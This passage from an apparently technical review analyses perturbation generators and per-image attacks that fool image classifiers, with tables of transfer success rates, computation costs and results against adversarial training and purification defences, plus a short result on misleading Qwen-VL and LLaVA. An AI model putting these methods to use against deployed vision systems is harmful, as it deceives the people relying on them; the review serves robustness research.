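The first term makes the perturbed image resemble the target image in the surrogate's feature space, and the second does the same for the perturbation alone. Neither term uses class scores. Sun and colleagues trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes, chosen to differ from one another, and kept the other 800 for testing, although the surrogate had been trained on all 1,000.

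The table gives their average success rates over eight networks, including the surrogate. ESMA is another generator conditioned on labels. TTP would have needed 200 generators, so the comparison with it covers only ten known classes.

| Surrogate | C-GSP, unknown | GAKer, unknown | C-GSP, known | ESMA, known | GAKer, known | TTP, ten known | GAKer, ten known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 16.40 | 41.99 | 61.37 | 58.71 | 58.51 | 65.41 |
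| VGG-19 | 0.07 | 10.20 | 24.72 | 26.17 | 26.22 | 36.98 | 25.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.04 | 15.97 | 37.38 | 31.65 | 50.66 | 64.85 | 59.45 |

The paper reports that GAKer's attack success rate beats other generators' by about 14.13 points on unknown classes and 4.23 on known ones. The 14.13-point figure is its average lead over C-GSP, which can't be expected to work on classes outside its training list. That average also includes results on the surrogate itself. On the unseen networks alone, GAKer's success rate on unknown classes averages about 10%.

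The second figure, 4.23, is presumably the mean of three very different results. On known classes, GAKer beats C-GSP by 10.5 points and ESMA by 5.5 but trails TTP by 3.3, which averages to 4.2. TTP does better than GAKer with two of the three surrogates.

GAKer is also far less successful on unknown classes than on known ones. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the victim, its success rate is 82.2% for known target classes and 26.0% for unknown ones. Training on more classes would probably narrow the gap only slightly, because raising the number of known classes from 200 to 500 still gave only 49.5% success on unknown classes, measured on the surrogate.

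The attack also affected Qwen-VL and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about pictures. When Sun and colleagues asked whether an unknown target class was present, Qwen-VL wrongly answered yes for 52.6% of perturbed images and 8.2% of clean ones, and LLaVA did so for 56.5% and 7.0%. It is much easier to make a model wrongly answer yes than to make it choose one particular label out of 1,000, so these rates can't be compared with those for classifiers.

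*AIM* also gives the generator a picture of the target, called the guiding image. At several layers, convolutions turn a resized copy of this picture into a scale α and a shift β for the generator's features h:

h′ = (1 + α) · h + β

Wang and colleagues call the method SIM in their benchmark, after this module. AIM's training loss pulls the surrogate's class scores and middle-layer features towards those of the guiding image and away from those of the original.

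The targeted tests cover only great grey owl, goose and French bulldog, so they don't show whether AIM works for many target classes. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, AIM averages 57.5% on nine unseen networks, against 36.5% for TTP. AIM also uses a different loss, so the guiding image may not be the main reason for the gap. The choice of guiding image still affects the results. For the owl, random images averaged 57.2% across all ten networks, two chosen by hand averaged 62.6% and 65.1%, and those chosen by CLIP score averaged only about 51%.

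*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a generator to match the features of a single "threat image" in a public encoder, a network that others build their classifiers on. The perturbation adapts to each photograph, but the threat image is part of the training set-up, so the method doesn't let one generator serve many targets.

### CD-MTA and targets from other datasets

CD-MTA, which Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, introduced, avoids class scores and the surrogate's final features altogether. One encoder inside the generator processes both the photograph and the target picture. The generator then combines their features position by position, which preserves the layout of the target picture. Its main loss is

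L = 1 − cos(f(x′), f(t))

where f now gives the features of a middle layer of the surrogate, on a grid of 14 by 14 positions. This is BIA's approach in reverse, since it moves the features towards another picture instead of away from the original. A smaller additional loss makes the generator's own encoder produce similar features for the perturbed image and the target picture.

On the 800 ImageNet classes absent from generator training, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rates are:

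| Method | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGNC | 1.84 | 2.09 | 1.66 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| GAKer | 26.02 | 23.80 | 23.05 | 5.85 | 1.44 |
| CD-MTA | 33.40 | 34.64 | 56.90 | 7.04 | 8.87 |

Text therefore helps very little with new classes, even though CLIP has probably learned most of them. CGNC would have to learn from 200 training classes how to turn a new text vector into pixels, whereas an example image already contains features the generator can copy.

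Gonçalves and colleagues also tested whether the methods overfit to the 200 training classes. They attacked with only unseen targets and counted how many of the resulting errors fell into a training class. The share was about 20% for random noise, as expected for 200 of 1,000 classes, and about the same for CD-MTA. It was about 30% for CGNC and GAKer, which is evidence of some overfitting, although most of their errors still fell outside the training classes.

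The harder test uses victims trained on seven other datasets, with the generator and surrogate trained only on ImageNet. If every image is tried with every target class, an attack that never changes the victim's prediction would still succeed in 1/K of attempts, where K is the number of classes. The table uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and averages over three victims for birds, aircraft and cars.

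| Victim's dataset | 1/K (%) | CGNC (%) | GAKer (%) | CD-MTA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 classes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| Aircraft, 100 classes | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Cars, 196 classes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| SVHN | 10.0 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 19.3 |

CD-MTA scores well above 1/K on birds, aircraft, cars, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, only slightly above it on CIFAR-10, and below it on STL-10. The low STL-10 and GAKer figures are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the test leaves out images that already belong to the target class. If it does, an ineffective attack would score much less than 1/K. But CGNC's figures are almost exactly what an ineffective attack would score with those images included.

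The results on birds, cars and aircraft are the clearest evidence that a targeted attack can work for classes the surrogate has no label for. These results are modest, at 9% to 15%, and the victim models probably started from ImageNet weights, which may have helped. CD-MTA's success on SVHN is surprising because untargeted BIA barely affected the SVHN classifier. However, CD-MTA has a larger perturbation budget than BIA (16 versus 10) and may be able to copy the target digit's outline as well as its texture.

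### Did earlier methods need the victim's training data?

A multi-target attack can work without the victim's training images. Yang and colleagues trained C-GSP on comics instead of ImageNet photographs, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and its average success on three ImageNet networks fell from 78.3% to 61.6%. Fang and colleagues also trained CGNC on comics and on MS-COCO photographs. Both methods use cross-entropy for the target class, so unlike TTP they need no images of that class. Gonçalves and colleagues claim that earlier multi-target methods require access to the victim's training data, which they call "data leakage". This is too strong if it means that the attacker must have the victim's images.

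These generators still depend on the surrogate, however. In all these experiments, the surrogate and the victim were both trained on ImageNet, and C-GSP and CGNC can only learn target classes for which the surrogate outputs a score. An attacker can download an ImageNet classifier, but may find no suitable surrogate if the victim's dataset and classes are private. GAKer's loss needs no class scores, but its test on ImageNet classes unknown to the generator used a surrogate that had already learned them.

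CD-MTA's own test on 800 ImageNet classes has the same limitation, because its surrogates were also trained on all 1,000 classes. Only its tests on other datasets avoid this limitation.

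## Whether and why generators transfer better than per-image attacks

Newer per-image iterative attacks transfer much better than older ones, and the best of them now beat perturbation generators. Papers on generators usually report that their method transfers much better than per-image attacks, but their comparisons often use old attacks, such as DIM from 2018.

### Generators in the 2026 benchmark

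Wang and colleagues tested generators and per-image attacks at a perturbation budget of 16. The per-image attacks ran for ten steps when untargeted and 300 when targeted. The benchmark averages success over 13 systems: a ResNet-50 (the surrogate for most of the per-image attacks), seven other ordinary networks, and five defences. The last column of the table averages only the seven other networks, so it better measures cross-model transfer.

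| Goal | Attack | Type | All 13 systems (%) | Seven other networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | MI-FGSM | Per-image | 38.3 | 34.3 |
| Untargeted | DIM | Per-image | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Untargeted | CDA | Generator | 69.6 | 76.7 |
| Untargeted | LTP | Generator | 75.1 | 87.5 |
| Untargeted | L2T | Per-image | 76.4 | 85.5 |
| Untargeted | MEF | Per-image | 77.5 | 86.7 |
| Untargeted | OPS | Per-image | 91.2 | 96.5 |
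| Targeted | Logit | Per-image | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Targeted | AIM | Generator | 23.2 | 28.7 |
| Targeted | TTP | Generator | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| Targeted | Everywhere Attack | Per-image | 41.3 | 54.0 |
| Targeted | M3D | Generator | 46.8 | 61.9 |
| Targeted | L2T | Per-image | 56.6 | 77.6 |

MEF, L2T and OPS still attack one image at a time, but they optimize each perturbation to work under varied conditions. MEF samples points around the current image to find a perturbation that stays effective when the image changes slightly. L2T alters the image before computing each gradient and learns during the attack which combinations of alterations work best. OPS, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (2025), treats the surrogate model like training data and augments it along with the image.

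LTP and CDA are far ahead of MI-FGSM and DIM, and only five of the benchmark's other untargeted attacks have a higher overall average than LTP. On the seven ordinary networks, LTP does slightly better than MEF and L2T, whose higher overall averages come from their results against the defences. OPS leads LTP on these networks almost entirely because of two transformers, ViT and PiT, where it succeeds on 90.6% and 95.3% of images, compared with 53.5% and 69.7% for LTP. Among the targeted attacks, M3D beats everything except L2T, which is ahead of it on six of the seven networks.

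Other generators do much worse. ADA, which is also designed to move the surrogate's attention to other parts of the image, averages 44.1% over the 13 systems, less than DIM. GE-AdvGAN, a later relative of AdvGAN, reaches 52.2%, and dSVA reaches 58.5%. So the strong results depend on which generator method an attacker uses.

### Which networks did the generators train against?

Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks from different categories can be misleading. An attacker can also combine methods from several categories.

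The generators and per-image attacks may also have used different surrogates. The benchmark's default surrogate is ResNet-50, which it restates for most per-image attacks but not for the generators. The scores suggest that some generators used other networks. An attack normally does best on the network that supplied its gradients, but ADA and GE-AdvGAN reach about 90% on VGG-16 and only 70% on ResNet-50. dSVA learns from the features of DINO and MAE, so its surrogate can't have been ResNet-50. LTP and CDA also do better on VGG-16, but they exceed 97% on both networks, so the difference is weak evidence.

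Older results from *TransferAttack*, the code library behind the benchmark, show how much a generator's score can depend on such choices. Between the June 2024 and 2026 results, CDA's fooling rate rose from 10.5% to 38.3% on ViT and from 37.4% to 91.6% on Visformer, another transformer. LTP's rose much less, from 45.1% to 53.5% on ViT and from 92.1% to 98.4% on Visformer. The two versions used different images, but that can hardly explain why CDA improved so much more than LTP. More likely, the CDA generator had a different surrogate or different training images. Whether CDA appears to transfer better than DIM also depends on the version. DIM beat CDA on every ordinary network in the 2024 results, but CDA beats DIM on all seven networks other than ResNet-50 in the 2026 results.

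In the targeted comparison, M3D and L2T were also probably aiming at different target classes. The benchmark's dataset assigns a target class to each image, and M3D and TTP would need a separate generator for every one of those classes, but Wang and colleagues seem to have used generators for only a few. The choice of target can greatly affect the success rate. In one test of the Logit attack, success was 83.8% when the target was the class the surrogate ranked second for the clean image, and 52.8% when it was the class ranked last of 1,000.

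### A better loss and more steps

That test comes from Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, who argue that targeted per-image attacks had only looked weak. Researchers typically stopped them within 20 steps, which is enough for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones, and used cross-entropy, which suits them badly. Logit keeps momentum and DIM's random resizing, adds a light smoothing of the gradient, and replaces the loss. If z_t is the surrogate's logit for the target class and p_t its probability, the attacker lowers one of these:

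L_CE = −log p_t

L_Logit = −z_t

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, these are the success rates after different numbers of steps:

| Loss | Victim | 20 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) | 300 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | DenseNet-121 | 26.9 | 39.4 | 42.6 |
| Logit | DenseNet-121 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| Cross-entropy | VGG-16 | 17.3 | 27.3 | 30.4 |
| Logit | VGG-16 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |

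The new loss and the extra steps work much better together than separately. On DenseNet-121, changing the loss at 20 steps adds 2.4 points, taking 300 steps with cross-entropy adds 15.7, and doing both adds 45.6.

Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the logit loss's advantage over cross-entropy to the size of its gradient. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target logit z_t is p_t − 1, which approaches zero as the surrogate's probability for the target class, p_t, approaches 1. The derivative of the logit loss is always −1. However, as with CDA's relativistic loss, the size of the gradient has little effect on an attack that normalises it.

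The two losses' gradients also differ in direction, which may matter more. Suppose the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.98 and two other classes 0.015 and 0.005. The cross-entropy gradient on the three logits is (−0.02, 0.015, 0.005), which has the same direction as (−1, 0.75, 0.25), while the logit loss's gradient is (−1, 0, 0). Cross-entropy therefore puts as much total weight on lowering the surrogate's other logits as on raising the target's, and an unseen network may rank different classes just below the target. An earlier version of *On Success and Simplicity* supports this, reporting that a well-known loss that raises the target's logit and lowers that of its strongest rival did about 20% worse than the plain logit loss with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The paper suggests that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and limits how high the target's logit can rise.

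Zhao, Liu and Larson also compared Logit directly with TTP on TTP's ten target classes. The group of four surrogates contains ResNets of different depths.

| Budget | Surrogate | TTP → DenseNet-121 | Logit → DenseNet-121 | TTP → VGG-16 | Logit → VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ResNet-50 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| 16 | Four ResNets | 92.9 | 99.4 | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| 8 | ResNet-50 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
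| 8 | Four ResNets | 63.2 | 92.6 | 66.2 | 87.0 |

At a budget of 16, TTP is slightly ahead with one surrogate, while Logit is slightly ahead with four. Logit does relatively better at a budget of 8. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest this is because TTP relies on recognisable patterns of the target class, which need larger perturbations. If the TTP generators were trained for a budget of 16, clipping their output to 8 would also disadvantage TTP but not Logit.

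Both rows with a single surrogate use ResNet-50, which is a good surrogate for per-image attacks. With VGG surrogates, the generator still appears to transfer much better. Logit reached the target on 13.2% of images when transferred from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121, while TTP had reached 45.77% with VGG-19 as its surrogate. These figures come from different papers, with different images and targets, but those differences probably can't account for a gap of more than 30 points. Whether generators transfer better in targeted attacks therefore seems to depend on the surrogate.

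### Why does Logit do so badly in the benchmark?

The 2026 benchmark also ran Logit on a ResNet-50 surrogate with a perturbation budget of 16 and 300 steps, but Logit's success rate on VGG-16 was only 22.8%, compared with 62.7% in the original paper. On the surrogate itself, Logit reached the target on 57.2% of images. Several other per-image attacks reached 100% on the surrogate, so 300 steps should be enough.

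The most likely cause is the newer ResNet weights that the benchmark recommends. In the 2024 results, Logit still reached 99.0% on a ResNet-18. The logit loss could fail on some networks because it ignores every class except the target. If an attack raises the target's logit from 1 to 9 while another class rises from 2 to 10, the loss improves by 8 but the classifier still doesn't choose the target. Po+Trip, a targeted attack whose loss depends on all the logits, reached 100% on the same surrogate. Checking which class has the highest logit on the failed images, and by how much, would confirm or rule out this explanation.

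In any case, 14.8% is a poor estimate of what Logit can do. Setting it against M3D's 46.8% would exaggerate the advantage of generators.

### Comparisons with the same loss

Comparing both kinds of attack with the same loss and surrogate is a fairer way to isolate the generator's effect. When Nakka and Salzmann did this with LTP's loss, the generator fooled classifiers on more than twice as many images as the ten-step per-image attack did.

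Results from several papers allow a similar comparison for targeted attacks. A per-image attack using cross-entropy and ResNet-50 reached the target on 42.6% of images on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps. CDA reached 73.57% with effectively the same loss, and the M3D team's control generator reached 81.73%. Generators trained with cross-entropy therefore do about as well as a per-image attack with the better loss.

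Generators seem to transfer better than per-image attacks when the loss is simple and the attack uses no technique designed to improve transfer. Researchers have suggested several reasons.

### Patterns that must work on many images

The earlier version of *On Success and Simplicity* proposes that universal and transferable perturbations both capture general characteristics of the data without overfitting to particular images or models. A generator has to fool the surrogate on thousands of images with one set of weights, so it can't build its attack around the details of any one image.

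It is less obvious why training on many images should help against other networks. A per-image attack is used on the same image it was optimised for, so it doesn't need to generalise to new images, only to avoid relying on quirks of the surrogate. Training on many images can help with that if most quirks are local, meaning that they exist around one image but not the next. A pattern that works on most images then has to exploit something the surrogate does consistently, which other networks are more likely to share.

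Training on many images could also explain why cross-entropy works better for generators than for per-image attacks. In a per-image attack, the gradient shrinks once the surrogate confidently misclassifies the image. In a batch, the images on which the attack still fails have the largest gradients, so the generator keeps learning from them.

*Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) tests a related idea without a generator. Its attack, SU, optimises a perturbation to work on both the whole image and a random crop, and makes the surrogate's features for the two more similar. Adding SU to ODI, an attack that renders the image onto random 3D objects, raised average targeted success by 6%, but the gain was small when SU was added to the logit loss alone. SU's results in the 2026 benchmark are even less encouraging, as it reaches the target class for every image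 on ResNet-50 but for only 6.2% of images on VGG-16.

Another experiment by Zhao, Liu and Larson shows that a pattern can work on many images and still be specific to one network. They ran Logit for 300 steps on a plain grey image, added the resulting perturbation to 1,000 photographs, and repeated this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. When they tested the perturbations on the network used to compute them, an average of 65.9% of the photographs received the target label on VGG-16 and 22.8% on ResNet-50. Although its patterns worked on more images, VGG-16 was the worse surrogate. Ordinary Logit attacks reached the target on 11.2% of images from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 and on 62.7% in the other direction.

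CDA's generators overfit VGG-16 even though they were trained on many images. OPS works on one image at a time and still averages 96.5% on the seven ordinary networks, apparently because varying the surrogate and the image gives it enough variety. Training on many images may therefore help generators simply by adding variety, which an attacker can also get in other ways.

The idea that per-image attacks overfit the surrogate may depend partly on how researchers measure success. *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2022) measured how far the true class falls in the victim's ranking instead of only whether it loses first place. By this measure, stronger iterative attacks transferred better than weak ones. An attack with more steps may therefore change fewer of the victim's top predictions but still disturb its ranking more.

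To isolate the effect of training on many images, an experimenter could train identical generators on 1, 100 and 10,000 images, with the same number of updates each, and test each one on its own training images. Every generator would then share a per-image attack's advantage of having been optimised for the images it attacks. If all of them fooled the surrogate equally well but those trained on more images fooled unseen networks more often, the number of images would be the cause.

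### Class-wide information in the training data

Naseer and colleagues argue that per-image attacks use the surrogate's class scores for a single image and ignore information about the class as a whole. *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) likewise attributes weak targeted transfer to overfitting and a lack of information about how images of the target class are distributed. TTP gets this information from 1,300 images of the target class.

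Pictures of the target class could explain TTP's lead over CDA, but not the advantage of generators in general. Neither M3D nor its cross-entropy control compares the generator's output with such pictures, yet both transferred at least as well as TTP from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. Untargeted generators such as LTP have no target class.

The surrogate already contains a lot of information about each class, and per-image attacks can extract it. When Zhao, Liu and Larson removed the perturbation budget, Logit produced patterns with recognisable features of the target using only the surrogate. TTP's patterns were clearer, which suggests that its training adds something, but TTP wasn't much more successful than Logit with ResNet-50.

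The training images could also help by showing the generator what photographs generally look like. This seems to matter little for cross-model transfer, because generators trained on comics or paintings often do about as well as those trained on ImageNet.

Running Logit's per-image procedure with TTP's loss and 1,300 target pictures would test this explanation directly. If that attack matched TTP when VGG-19 was the surrogate, the pictures would explain the gap. If it stayed near 13%, the cause would have to be something else about training a generator.

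### The generator's architecture

A per-image attack can change every pixel independently, while a generator produces its changes through convolutions, which apply the same filters at every position. Similar areas of an image therefore tend to receive similar textures. The upsampling layers also build the output from a coarser grid. Both properties favour smooth, repeated patterns, whatever loss is used in training. The circular textures that BIA and LTP generators spread over photographs fit this, although they could also come from the features the surrogate responds to most strongly.

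Smoothness alone doesn't seem to help against ordinary networks. TIM, a per-image attack that smooths the gradient before each step, averages 31.1% on the benchmark's seven ordinary networks, slightly less than MI-FGSM does without smoothing. Smoothing also made CDA's generator trained on paintings less successful against ordinary networks.

Repetition is a more promising explanation, at least for targeted attacks. Everywhere Attack places features of the target in many parts of the image, and it reached a 16.4% success rate from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, where its baseline almost always failed. A convolutional generator might produce such repetition without being designed to. Still, 16.4% is well below the 42.9% that a TTP generator trained on paintings achieved against ResNet-50 with VGG-19 as its surrogate.

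Using a network to generate perturbations can't be enough to make them transfer well, because Baluja and Fischer's early generators were also networks and transferred poorly. But those generators attacked small digit classifiers, so the comparison with ImageNet is loose.

Training a generator on a single image would isolate the effect of its architecture on transfer. One run would adjust the generator's weights to attack that image, and a second would adjust the image's pixels directly, with the same surrogate, loss and number of steps. Neither attack could learn from other images, so any difference in transfer would come from the generator's architecture. Repeating the test on a few hundred images would take much less computation than training an ordinary generator.

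### More optimisation

Generators may also transfer better because they get more computation. Zhang and colleagues train BIA on about 1.2 million images. For a 1,000-image benchmark, that averages about 1,200 passes through the surrogate per attacked image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

Per-image attacks can improve with more computation, as Logit does between 20 and 300 steps. Many of the strongest recent attacks also compute several gradients at each step, on different copies of the image. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires more computation and recommend that papers report how much they use. This extra computation probably accounts for some of the lead that MEF, L2T and OPS have over DIM.

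But more steps help little, if at all, when the objective leads the attack to overfit. With cross-entropy loss and ResNet-50 as the source model, going from 100 to 300 steps raised success on DenseNet-121 by only 3.2 points, which was still about 30 points below CDA's. For transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, the success rate was 0.7% after 20 steps and 0.6% after 300. I-FGSM does worse on unseen networks with ten steps than with one. More training doesn't explain the differences between generators either, since TTP could beat GAP and CDA with a twentieth of their training.

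The obvious control is to repeat Nakka and Salzmann's per-image test of the LTP loss with 1,200 steps instead of ten. If the average fooling rate rose from 41.8% to nearly the generator's level, computation would explain most of the gap. A fuller test would give both attacks the same total number of surrogate passes and plot success against that number. It should include an attack such as OPS, since an attacker who can run 1,200 passes per image has no reason to use a simple method.

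On current evidence, more computation probably improves transfer mainly when the images or surrogate models vary during optimization. Cross-entropy attacks on single images gain little from additional steps, but more computation can improve transfer for generators, which train on a new batch at every update, and for per-image attacks that vary the image or the surrogate. M3D also fits this account because its second surrogate adds variety.

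### What a training run costs

Each step of a basic per-image attack sends one perturbed image forward through the surrogate and a gradient back, and BIA does the same for each training image. A training run that processes T perturbed images therefore uses as many passes through the surrogate as attacking T/k images individually, with k steps per image.

For BIA, T is 1.2 million. TTP trains for 20 passes over 50,000 images, and on each pass an augmented copy of every image also goes through the generator and the surrogate, so T is 2 million for each target class.

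| Training run | Perturbed images through the surrogate | Equal to ten-step attacks on | Equal to 300-step attacks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIA | 1.2 million | 120,000 images | 4,000 images |
| TTP, one target | 2 million | 200,000 images | about 6,700 images |
| TTP, ten targets | 20 million | 2 million images | about 67,000 images |

Training a generator takes as much computation as attacking fewer images when the per-image attack averages several gradients. An attack that takes ten steps and uses 20 altered copies of the image at each step would need 200 passes per image, so training BIA would take as much computation as attacking 6,000 images.

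These figures understate the computation needed for training. BIA also passes each clean image through the surrogate, TTP passes real images of the target class through it, and both run the generator forward and backward at every update. Timings suggest that a generator has to be used on somewhat more images before it saves time over per-image attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson needed about three seconds per image for 300 steps on one graphics card. *S4ST* estimates that training one M3D generator takes ten hours, which is enough time to attack 12,000 images at that speed, although the hardware may have differed.

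Targeted generators are at the greatest disadvantage when the attacker wants many different target classes. To attack 1,000 images with a different target for each, Logit needs 300,000 passes, while TTP would need 1,000 generators and 2 billion passes.

After training, however, a generator needs very little time for each new image. GAP's generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image, roughly 10,000 times less than Logit's three seconds, though these times again come from different hardware. For someone perturbing video, the time saved could make up for the training time after 4,000 frames, which is a little over two minutes of video at 30 frames per second.

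## How generators fare against robust classifiers

Engineers can protect a classifier by changing how they train it or by cleaning each image before classifying it. Papers call classifiers protected in either way "robust" or "defended", but perturbation generators fool some of them almost as easily as undefended classifiers and barely affect others.

### What the defences do

Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training data. In its most common form, the perturbations target the network's own current weights θ, and training aims for

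min_θ Σ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} J(x + δ, y)

For each batch, an attack such as PGD searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on the latest weights (the max). An ordinary update then lowers the loss on the perturbed images (the min). The bound ε on δ is the strength of the training. On ImageNet, the most common strength is 4/255, according to *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024). This is a quarter of the usual attack budget of 16/255.

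Running an N-step attack on every batch makes training about N times slower. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, replaced the N steps with a single FGSM step from a random starting point and trained an ImageNet classifier in 12 hours. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with FGSM steps that started from the clean image classified 85% of clean test images correctly, but none after a PGD attack. Starting from a random point instead raised accuracy under the attack to 44%. Both networks are "adversarially trained", so the term means little unless the kind and strength of the training are also given.

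Ensemble adversarial training takes some perturbations from other networks with fixed weights and the rest from single-step attacks on the network being trained. The classifier therefore learns to resist perturbations that transfer from the other networks, but single-step attacks search for the classifier's own weaknesses less thoroughly than PGD.

The remaining defences in these experiments work in other ways:

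| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Training on stylised images | The training photographs are repainted, so that texture no longer identifies the object |
| Randomised smoothing (RS) | The classifier labels many copies of the image with random noise added, and the most frequent label wins |
| HGD | A denoising network cleans the image first |
| NRP | A purifying network, trained without labels, cleans the image first |
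| DiffPure | A diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it, ideally along with the perturbation |

HGD's denoiser learns to make the classifier's internal features for the cleaned image match those for the original, unperturbed image. Matching only the pixels would leave small errors that can grow from layer to layer.

### CDA against ensemble adversarial training

The strongest results for generators against adversarially trained models come from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. All three target models in the table below underwent ensemble adversarial training, and "ens3" and "ens4" give the number of networks in the ensemble. The paper's generators, labeled CDA, were trained against an Inception-v3 without adversarial training. TI-DIM, the best per-image attack in the comparison, combines DIM's random resizing with TIM's gradient smoothing. The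 figures are success rates at a perturbation budget of 16.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inception-v3 (ens3) | Inception-v3 (ens4) | Inception-ResNet-v2 (ens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Inception-v3 | 24.2 | 24.3 | 13.0 |
| TI-DIM | Inception-v3 | 46.9 | 47.1 | 37.4 |
| TI-DIM | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 61.3 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| CDA, comics | Inception-v3 | 39.3 | 46.8 | 23.3 |
| CDA, ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 55.4 | 60.5 | 36.4 |
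| CDA, ImageNet, smoothed | Inception-v3 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| CDA, paintings | Inception-v3 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 64.8 |
| CDA, paintings, smoothed | Inception-v3 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 75.9 |

(The table omits the smoothed comics generator because its published figures are identical to those for TI-DIM with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, which is probably a copying error.)

With the same surrogate, the smoothed paintings generator succeeds on 85.2% of images against the first victim, and TI-DIM succeeds on 46.9%. Their average success rates are 81.7% and 43.8%, an absolute gain of 38 points. The CDA paper reports an "absolute gain" of 86.5%, but that figure is the relative increase. TI-DIM does much better with Inception-ResNet-v2 as its surrogate, which narrows the gap to 21 points.

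Smoothing accounts for much of the generators' success. It adds 9 to 16 points for the paintings generator and 18 to 33 for the ImageNet generator. Without it, the comics generator does worse than TI-DIM on all three victim classifiers. But TI-DIM also uses smoothing, so the unsmoothed generators should be compared with DIM, which they beat easily.

Errors on clean images probably explain little of this. *NatADiff* (2025) reports that two adversarially trained networks, AdvInc and AdvRes, misclassified 5.8% and 3.0% of its clean images, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

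The CDA paper's second test, on 5,000 images, gave weaker results. The smoothed paintings generator raised the ens3 network's error rate by 47.8 points at a budget of 16 and by 73.1 points at a budget of 32. Since the error rate can't exceed 100%, the 73.1-point rise means the network misclassified at most 27% of the clean images, and therefore at most 75% after the attack at a budget of 16. That is at least ten points below the 85.2% in the first test, so the choice of images evidently matters. In the second test, the universal perturbation from *Regional Homogeneity* raised the same network's error rate by 32.5 points, compared with 33.9 for the unsmoothed paintings generator and 5.5 for GAP. A fixed pattern designed to defeat defences can therefore do about as well as a CDA generator without smoothing.

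### Why longer training can hurt

Training a CDA generator for longer improves its transfer to ordinary networks. In the CDA paper, however, a generator trained on paintings became less successful against an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training as the generator's training went on. The paper therefore stops training early for adversarially trained victims.

To use early stopping, the attacker has to know or guess that the victim is adversarially trained, and needs another adversarially trained model to find the best stopping point. Choosing that point on the victim would overstate how well the attack works against an unseen model. The attacker also has to know or guess the victim's training before using smoothing, because smoothing reduces success against ordinary networks, although a wrong guess lowers the paintings generator's success by only a few points.

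The paper gives two explanations for the effect of longer training. The first is that ordinary and adversarially trained models rely on different features. The second is that the generator, which trains only against an ordinary network, gradually learns to produce the kind of perturbation that the adversarially trained model already resists. The second explanation makes most sense for ensemble adversarial training, where some of the training perturbations come from other, fixed networks.

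Another possible explanation is that early stopping and smoothing both help by limiting fine detail, which adversarially trained models may mostly ignore. In the paper's pictures, the generator's patterns were smooth after one pass and had strong local detail after ten. However, a very smooth output leaves a weaker perturbation after projection. A 3-by-3 kernel worked best, and larger ones lowered success against both kinds of model.

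Per-image attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues give some independent evidence that smoothness helps. TIM's gradient smoothing doesn't help against ordinary networks, but TIM succeeds against DiffPure on 32.3% of images, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. TIM also leads by 7.5 percentage points against HGD and 5.1 against randomised smoothing. Its lead is only 1.1 points against an adversarially trained model, so fooling such a model must take more than smoothness.

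Smoothing the CDA generator's output after every pass, not only at the end, would help separate these explanations. If the decline disappeared, the growing detail would be the cause. If smoothed outputs from later passes still did worse than those from earlier ones, the generator must also have moved towards different features.

### TTP and weak adversarial training

Targeted attacks are much more sensitive to adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP generators against an ordinary ResNet-50, or against four ordinary ResNets together, and tested them on ResNet-50s with various kinds of robust training. They give the strengths of the l-infinity training only as 0.5 and 1, but the networks come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which lists models with the same clean accuracies at strengths of 0.5/255 and 1/255. The strengths are therefore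 half a brightness level and one level.

The table gives the share of images that received the target label, averaged over ten target classes. AugMix is a training method that mixes several altered copies of each photograph.

| Victim's training | Clean accuracy | TTP, budget 16 | TTP with four surrogates, budget 16 | TTP, budget 32 | TTP with four surrogates, budget 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
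| AugMix | 77.53 | 73.09 | 88.79 | 78.66 | 89.96 |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 74.59 | 87.40 | 92.96 | 91.27 | 94.15 |
| Stylised images only | 60.18 | 30.17 | 57.75 | 41.52 | 70.70 |
| Adversarial, l2 strength 0.1 | 74.78 | 45.40 | 74.95 | 75.97 | 90.42 |
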